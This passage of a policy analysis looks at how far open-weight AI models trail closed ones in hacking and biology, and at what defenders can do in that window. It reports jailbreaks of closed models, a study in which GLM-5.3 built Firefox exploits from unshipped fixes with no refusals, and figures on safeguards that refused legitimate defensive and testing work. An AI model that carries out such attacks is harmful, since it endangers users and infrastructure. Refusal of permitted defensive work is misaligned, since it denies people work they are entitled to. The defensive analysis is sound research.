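| State programme | Few obstacles that a model could remove | Matters least, because the programme already has experts |

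The second row worries us most because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, carry out the instructions and learn from a failed experiment. A model's higher test score is therefore more likely to mean real help for a biologist than for a novice. Someone who already works in a laboratory can also avoid some of the checks that would stop an outsider from buying materials. Trained biologists are far fewer than novices, and very few of them would want to kill anyone, but they are the group for which months of lag could make a practical difference. Nobody has published a laboratory trial on them with any model.

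### Hacking that could kill many people

Most hacking tests involve stealing data or taking over computers. To kill many people, a cyberattack would usually have to do one of two things. It could stop a service that people need to stay alive, such as hospital care, heating or clean water, for long enough to harm them. Or it could make machinery operate dangerously, for example by causing a chemical plant to release toxic gas.

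Duration matters greatly for the first kind. Hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015, but operators restored it within hours by switching equipment manually. An attack that staff can reverse this quickly is unlikely to cause mass deaths, but one that destroyed equipment or hit many hospitals at once might.

Attacks on hospitals need the least specialised skill. Hospitals depend on ordinary computers for patient records, test results and scheduling, so someone who can break into a company's network can probably disrupt a hospital too. The general hacking lag of four to seven months is therefore a fair guide to this threat. Deaths would come from delayed treatment, and the number would depend on how many hospitals the attack reached and how well staff could work without computers.

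To attack a power station, waterworks or chemical plant, an attacker has to get from the office network to the industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. Causing lasting damage then requires understanding the particular plant, including the safety devices and operators that would normally prevent an accident. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks could still fail at this stage.

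Existing tests show that open-weight models are getting better at breaking into networks, the early part of an infrastructure attack. But the tests behind the hacking lags in the earlier sections did not cover industrial control systems, so they don't show whether an open-weight model could damage a plant or how far open-weight models trail closed ones at that task.

We expect the lag for a complete attack on a plant to be at least as long as for other long attacks, where DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by more than seven months. Such an attack is longer than a break-in alone, and the details of a particular plant are often not public, so a model can't have learned them in training. A group with a control engineer would need the model only for breaking in, so the relevant lag would be the shorter one for entering networks and building exploits.

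## Why does the lag exist, and is it shrinking?

Open-weight developers trail mainly because they have much less computing power. They stay within months of the leaders because they can copy methods, train on closed models' answers and release new models quickly. The general lag has shown no clear trend since mid-2025, moving between about three and eight months depending on which model came out last. The hacking lag was shorter in 2026 than in 2025.

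### False trends from mixed methods

Estimates of the general lag have fallen, risen and fallen again since 2024, mostly because the methods changed. Epoch AI estimated about a year in 2024 and three months in October 2025. CAISI's May 2026 estimate was eight months, and yaroslavvb's figure for June 2026 was 3.4 months.

Epoch's estimate of the lag fell from a year to three months, but this can't be taken as progress by open-weight developers because the old and new methods disagree about 2024. The three-month estimate is an average over the 34 months from January 2023 to October 2025, which include all of 2024. If the lag had been 12 months throughout 2024, the average would have exceeded four months even with no lag in the other 22.

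Epoch measured the lag with the same method in October 2025 and May 2026. The average lag rose from three months to four and the score gap from about 7 points to 8, which Mantell and Stewart describe as a slight widening. The change is weak evidence of a trend. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the newer score gap a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, which includes the old figure. The two averages also cover very different lengths of time.

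Taking every score from one edition of the index makes the comparison fairer. The table below lists the record-setting open-weight models from July 2025 to May 2026 in Epoch AI's data, and how much earlier a closed model first scored higher.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model to score higher | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months |
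| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |

The lag rose and fell with no clear trend. Individual figures are also sensitive to small differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5, and scoring a tenth of a point higher would have cut its lag by at least two months. The newsletter Interconnects reports a similar lack of trend over a longer period, with the ECI lag staying at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025.

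Some of the change in the gap may be cyclical. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, one leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. Evaluators will therefore see the gap widening if they measure early in a cycle and narrowing if they measure late.

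### Do AISI and CAISI disagree?

AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed. It was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in mid-2026. CAISI's general estimate is that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady lead. Eight months is longer than most earlier figures, but CAISI did not write that the lag was widening.

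CAISI's and AISI's results are compatible when hacking and general ability are considered separately. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it found a lag of about six months overall but only about four in hacking, where its tests overlap with AISI's. AISI also found a lag of about four months on narrow tasks.

Timing may matter too. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Epoch's scores for open-weight models also barely rose that autumn. This slowdown came after the models in AISI's 2025 measurements and before those in its 2026 study, so comparing the two periods misses it.

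The lag in hacking has probably shrunk, but it's uncertain by how much. AISI hasn't published its 2025 tests, the ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap, and the 2026 range is based on two models. GLM-5.3 has since come close to the closed models of April 2026, and in September CAISI put its lag at about four months, so the shorter lag seems to have persisted after April's large advances.

CAISI's scores and the ECI may misstate the lag in practical use. Interconnects points out that the evaluators run coding tests with a simple, standard program, whereas developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code. The practical lag is longer than measured if closed models benefit more from those tools, and shorter if open-weight models do.

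### Computing power

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, and they have far less computing power than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with less computing power trains smaller models. It also tests fewer ideas, because AI companies use most of their computing for experiments.

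American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and domestic chips don't make up the difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. The operating buildings have computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

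The shortage will probably last. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of fast memory for AI chips in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These figures describe Huawei better than they describe any one AI developer. Horinger probably serves many customers, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad or obtain smuggled ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips.

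The shortage of computing power explains why open-weight models trail, but if it were the only factor, we would expect a longer lag than evaluators find. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative, is about 11 times higher. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months after GPT-5's release.

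A rough formula shows how much help from elsewhere this requires. Suppose that ability depends only on effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. If the leaders have G times as much as a follower, and everyone's effective compute grows g times a year, then:

lag in years = log G / log g

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and computing power grows tenfold a year, the lag is one year. A shortcut that makes the follower's computing three times as effective cuts the disadvantage to 3.3-fold and the lag to about six months. A sixfold improvement cuts the lag to less than three months. The growth rate is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but at that rate, three- to sixfold improvements would produce lags close to the observed ones.

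### Copying methods and hiring people

Followers can avoid the work of discovery by copying what the leaders have found, and they also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less computing power.

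Copying can't bring the lag to zero. Epoch points out that a company that understood a closed model's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leaders kept advancing. The delay is shorter when a developer only has to train an existing model further. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made this way, eight weeks after releasing GLM-5.2.

Closed developers can use published research too, and open-weight developers publish more of their work. DeepSeek, for instance, has published efficient training methods that anyone can use. Published research therefore speeds up the whole field, and it helps open-weight developers catch up only to the extent that they had more to learn from it than closed developers did.

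Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but there is little evidence that this shortens the lag. Some have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral, while others have moved from poorer organisations to richer ones. Epoch estimates that the leading developers pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

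### Training on closed models' answers

Distillation, in the industry's loose sense, means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how companies with little computing power keep up. It tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, trained partly through distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed to that result, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Distillation needs only a modest amount of data. About four billion tokens were enough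 to pass on much of R1's ability to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on R1's answers, with these results:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
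| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematical skill but scored less than half as high as R1 on science. Small models can store fewer facts, so an evaluator who tested only mathematics would have greatly overestimated how much the model had learned from R1.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argues in *GLM-5.3: How Chinese labs keep stride with the frontier* (2026) that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to using more computing to train it on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. The model learns from these tasks by trial and error, and a developer can't get the tasks or the software that runs them from Claude's answers. Developers can buy them, however, and American data companies have reportedly begun selling to Chinese developers.

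Both accounts can be right about different stages of training. Distillation gives a model initial gains with little compute, and trial and error then improves it further. Epoch also says that distillation can't fully explain gains in reasoning. Trial and error is the better explanation for GLM-5.3's improvement over its predecessor, since both have the same base model.

### Does distillation pass on less hacking skill?

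Closed models' filters block many requests for help with attacks, so training data collected from those models should contain few answers about hacking. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that the filtering could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 76% for the leading American models.

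If the explanation is correct, filters slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models as well as stopping individual attackers. But the explanation is only a hypothesis, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, lagging less in hacking than in general ability. Hacking also draws heavily on programming, which closed models teach freely. Kimi K3's large score gap may reflect the big advances of spring 2026 rather than a weakness in Moonshot's data, because it was measured against the newest American models, some of which probably came out after those advances. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for the test. The results confirm that those models have abilities ordinary users can't easily reach, but don't show why Kimi K3 lacks them.

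An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train two copies of one base model on the same number of answers from the same teacher, with the teacher's filters on for one copy and off for the other. If the hypothesis is right, the copies should be about equal at ordinary programming, but the one trained with filters on should be clearly worse at building exploits. Researchers could use an open-weight teacher with a separate filter added, so they wouldn't need a closed developer's permission. They would then train both copies further by trial and error on hacking tasks to see whether the difference lasts. If it disappears quickly, filters would only briefly delay a developer like Z.ai.

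Biology provides a weaker test of the hypothesis, which predicts longer lags on topics that are more tightly restricted in closed models. Open-weight models do trail by longer on rare expert knowledge than on routine molecular biology, but smaller models also retain rare facts less well, so either explanation could account for the longer lag.

### Developers' choice to release weights

The lag depends on the best open-weight model that developers choose to publish, which may not be the best they could publish. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.6 closed, GLM-5.1 would have been the best open-weight model in Epoch's data at the end of May 2026, and the lag, counted to May 28, would have been 9.7 months instead of 6.3.

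Companies change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in July 2024 calling open-source AI the way forward. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Baidu went the other way and released its ERNIE 4.5 model openly, citing DeepSeek's success.

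Meta's earlier releases show that a company with plenty of computing power can shorten the lag. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 11 times as much computing as DeepSeek used for V3 later that year. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Llama scored within half a point of GPT-4o, which was ten weeks older. Meta's releases may help explain why Epoch's average lags for open-weight models are shorter than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average since 2023, although differences in method could also contribute.

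### Models that developers hold back

Published lags compare released models, but a closed developer may have a better unreleased one. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate of the lag is probably too low for this reason. Lambert thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a finished model while Z.ai takes days, and that this is probably the largest reason Chinese developers appear so close.

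The lag between finished models equals the published lag, plus the time the closed developer held back its model, minus the time the open-weight developer held back its own. For example, if the published lag is five months, and the closed developer waited two months and the open-weight developer two weeks, then the lag between finished models is six and a half months. Outsiders rarely know these waiting times, so they can't apply this correction reliably.

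Developers held models back more openly in 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Separately, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

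Anthropic's pause on releases stops its public models from improving but not its internal ones. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in December and releases it in June, on the same day that an equally capable open-weight model comes out. An evaluator who counts from release dates would report no lag, although Anthropic had the capability six months earlier. OpenAI and Google haven't joined the pause, so the public frontier will still advance if either releases a better model than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

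The training delay slows Anthropic's internal progress, but probably not by much. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

An attacker can't use an unreleased model without stealing it, so the published lag is a fair guide to how long open-weight models have trailed what the public can use. The lag between finished models, released or not, matters more for competition between developers. A company can use its best internal models to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI expects this to become much more important within a few years. The leaders could then extend their lead even if their advantage in computing stayed the same.

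### What would make the lag jump

If a closed developer made a breakthrough, the lag would grow by a month for each month that no open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the slow growth of Chinese chip production. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening.

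A leading laboratory could almost eliminate the lag in a day, but only by openly releasing its best model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was not its best; GPT-5, released two days later, scored nine ECI points higher.

An American ban on open releases would do little to the lag while the strongest open-weight models come from China. American policy has so far concentrated on closed models, and as of August 2026 the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A Chinese ban would matter far more, because although existing weights would stay in circulation, the lag would grow every month until developers elsewhere released better open models.

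Theft of a closed model's weights could end the lag. If the thieves published the weights, everyone would have the frontier model immediately. Thieves who kept the weights for themselves would also have the model, but the theft could go unnoticed and published estimates of the lag would stay the same.

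## What can defenders do with a few months' notice?

With a few months' notice, defenders can find thousands of software flaws but can't repair most of them. The main biological defences take a year or more, which is probably longer than open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology.

### The preparation-time argument

AISI describes open-weight models' lag in hacking as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. This protects people fully only if defenders get the ability before attackers do, can use it to remove weaknesses, and finish doing so before a comparable open-weight model comes out.

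Finishing in time is the hardest condition, but the lag has some value even if defenders finish late. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, and defenders start when the closed model appears. If attackers got the ability on the same day, people would go unprotected for 24 months. With a six-month lag, they would go unprotected for 18 months, a quarter less. If defenders wait to start until an open-weight model has the ability, people go unprotected for the full 24 months despite the lag.

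### Who got a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. The project started with about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software, and Anthropic later added more. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, mentions reports that unauthorised people gained access to the model within days.

Most organisations had to wait until October 6, when Anthropic opened a wider programme for security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 39 days. Before October 6, vetted teams outside Glasswing could use weaker Claude models with fewer safeguards, but not Mythos. Hospitals and small companies therefore benefited from the head start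 mainly through updates from their software suppliers.

### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Finding flaws was the easy part. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By July, they had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

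The number of flaws the partners repaired is much harder to determine, because they often fix their own software without announcing it, but the known examples are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 through a separate product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had paid staff repairing their own code.

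Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, shows a slower pace. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. More than half of the reports had not gone through the outside review, so some may be wrong.

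VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's total of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report. Anthropic's total is therefore the better measure of repairs.

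Maintainers will probably fix more than 12% of these flaws eventually. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September 8 and November 2, so many of the reports were less than two months old.

But repairs are also slow because too few people are available to make them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Checking false reports also leaves maintainers less time to repair real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

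A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Software developers customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. If a developer uses all 90 and its users take another three months to install the patch, the flaw stays open for about 180 days, which is longer than the 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By Anthropic's figures, maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. At that speed the total is about 104 days, so users would have the patch installed before the weights were released only if someone reported the flaw in the first five or six weeks.

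VulnCheck thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. The low count is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but we can't tell much from it about whether the head start helped defenders, because a flaw they fix before attackers find it also counts as unexploited.

More worryingly, over a fifth of the ledger's entries are duplicates, according to VulnCheck's data. If many of these are flaws that other people found independently, an attacker with a similar model would probably find many of the same flaws, including those not yet fixed.

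### GLM-5.3 and unshipped Firefox fixes

Repairing a flaw can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes repaired source code before it ships the new version of Firefox, so anyone can study the repair to find the flaw in the version people still use. The time between publication and release is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of it.

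For each of six Firefox versions, the researchers gave the model the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of release. They told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave it no further help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

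GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, which Mozilla had released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise and met no refusals, even from Z.ai's own service.

An attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The six successes were not fully independent either, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, after the researchers reported it, which should make such attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed, though a stronger model or better prompts might succeed.

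Keeping source code private offers only limited protection. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 Windows patches without the source code. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this task, but they expect the threat to grow.

The Firefox result shows how fast updates have to be. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes become public at random times and go out with the next weekly update, they wait three and a half days on average. GLM-5.3 needed between half a day and two days to produce a working exploit, so an attacker would have one for roughly two or three days before the update shipped, and longer against people slow to install it. With a release every four weeks, that period would be nearly two weeks.

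Ament and colleagues recommend releasing fixes faster, which shortens this exposure, and keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, which avoids the exposure unless attackers can work out the flaw from the finished program. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

Deadlines for fixing software flaws are also getting shorter. According to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026), Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028. This pushes developers to work faster but leaves users exposed if developers miss the deadline.

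Glasswing's results therefore help people who update quickly much more than people who don't, because each published fix may point attackers to a flaw that remains open on systems that haven't been updated.

### Biological defences take longer than the lag

Biological weaknesses are "drastically harder to patch" than software ones, as Teran puts it. We estimated that open-weight models trail closed models in biology by about six months, give or take three or four months. The COVID-19 pandemic and the slow progress of American rules on DNA orders give a rough idea of how long the main defences take to put in place.

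| Defence | Period | Time taken | Multiple of a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine, from published genome to authorisation in Britain and the US | January to December 2020 | 11 months | About 2 |
| Full vaccination of about half the world's people | January 2020 to the end of 2021 | About 24 months | 4 |
| Enough respirator masks for US regulators to advise hospitals to stop reusing disposable ones | March 2020 to April 2021 | About 13 months | About 2 |
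| US DNA-order screening, from voluntary federal guidance to a Senate bill to make it compulsory | October 2010 to February 2026 | Over 15 years | About 30 |

Even a much faster vaccine wouldn't fit into the lag as the table suggests. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. That is shorter than six months, but the 100 days start only after an outbreak. When a closed model gets better at virology, defenders still don't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. During the lag, they can build factories and test general vaccine methods, but they can't make the vaccine itself.

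Early access to a model also helps defenders less in biology than in software. OpenAI has given selected partners, including the vaccine maker Moderna, early access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research. Such a model might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to run the trials and manufacture the doses.

Masks don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen, so governments can stockpile them years before anyone needs them. They can improve ventilation early for the same reason. There is no reason to wait for a dangerous model before starting this work, so the lag between closed and open-weight models shouldn't set its deadline.

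DNA screening is the closest equivalent to patching software. A defender with early access to a strong model could look for dangerous orders that suppliers' screening software misses. Fixing the software might take only weeks, but getting every supplier to use the fixed version takes much longer. The Senate bill would require American suppliers to screen orders and verify customers, but in the spring Teran thought it was unclear whether the bill would advance within 6 to 18 months. Analysts have also warned that the bill's screening method, which looks for similarity to known sequences, might miss new designs made with AI.

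For some abilities the preparation time is already over. Open-weight models have outscored expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions since 2025.

### The dispute over open release

If a few months aren't enough, governments could try to stop developers from releasing dangerous weights. Developers who publish weights usually argue that a new model adds little to what attackers can already do, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and Reflection did for Beam. This argument is hard to rebut when an equally capable model is already public, because blocking the new one would deprive everyone else of a useful tool without reducing what attackers can do.

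The argument is weaker for GLM-5.3. Exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, but after August it could be done with a model that anyone could download. Attackers can also benefit from running a model privately, even if its abilities aren't new. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use private models to run teams of hacking agents at many stages of an attack. With a closed model, the provider might notice.

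Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can be used to stop millions more. Defenders can also use an open-weight model without anyone's permission, whereas the safeguards on closed models can obstruct their work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked all 50 simulated attack tasks at the first prompt for ordinary customers. They still blocked 46 in the defensive-work tier of Anthropic's new programme for vetted teams. Only the tier for authorised attack testing, open to organisations but not individuals, had no blocks.

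Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His best argument is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

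We think Delangue is right about organisations like Hugging Face, which have skilled staff and control their own systems, and Papadatos is right about most others. The Firefox study supports Papadatos, since an exploit that takes two days to build can be used for months against people who don't update. Delangue's argument is even weaker in biology, because a defence against one pathogen usually doesn't work against another.

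### Are closed models' safeguards still worth their cost?

An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own and companies' systems.

Safeguards on closed models are useful even when the lag is short, although a short lag limits what they can achieve. Without them, attackers could use each new closed model on the day it came out, and defenders would have no time to prepare. By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed developer usually has a better model, with safeguards that restrict access to its newer abilities. Attackers therefore stay months behind for as long as the safeguards hold and the lag persists.

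Defenders' options during those months depend on every leading developer's safeguards, because an attacker needs only one provider with weak ones. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Filters on closed models block some legitimate requests from defenders and researchers. We think filtering is usually still worthwhile for abilities that no open-weight model has. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, a filter mostly inconveniences honest users, and the provider could relax it for them while continuing to watch for abuse.

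We would be slower to relax safeguards in biology, where it is less certain that an open-weight model really has the same ability. A mistake there could lead to many deaths before a vaccine was ready.
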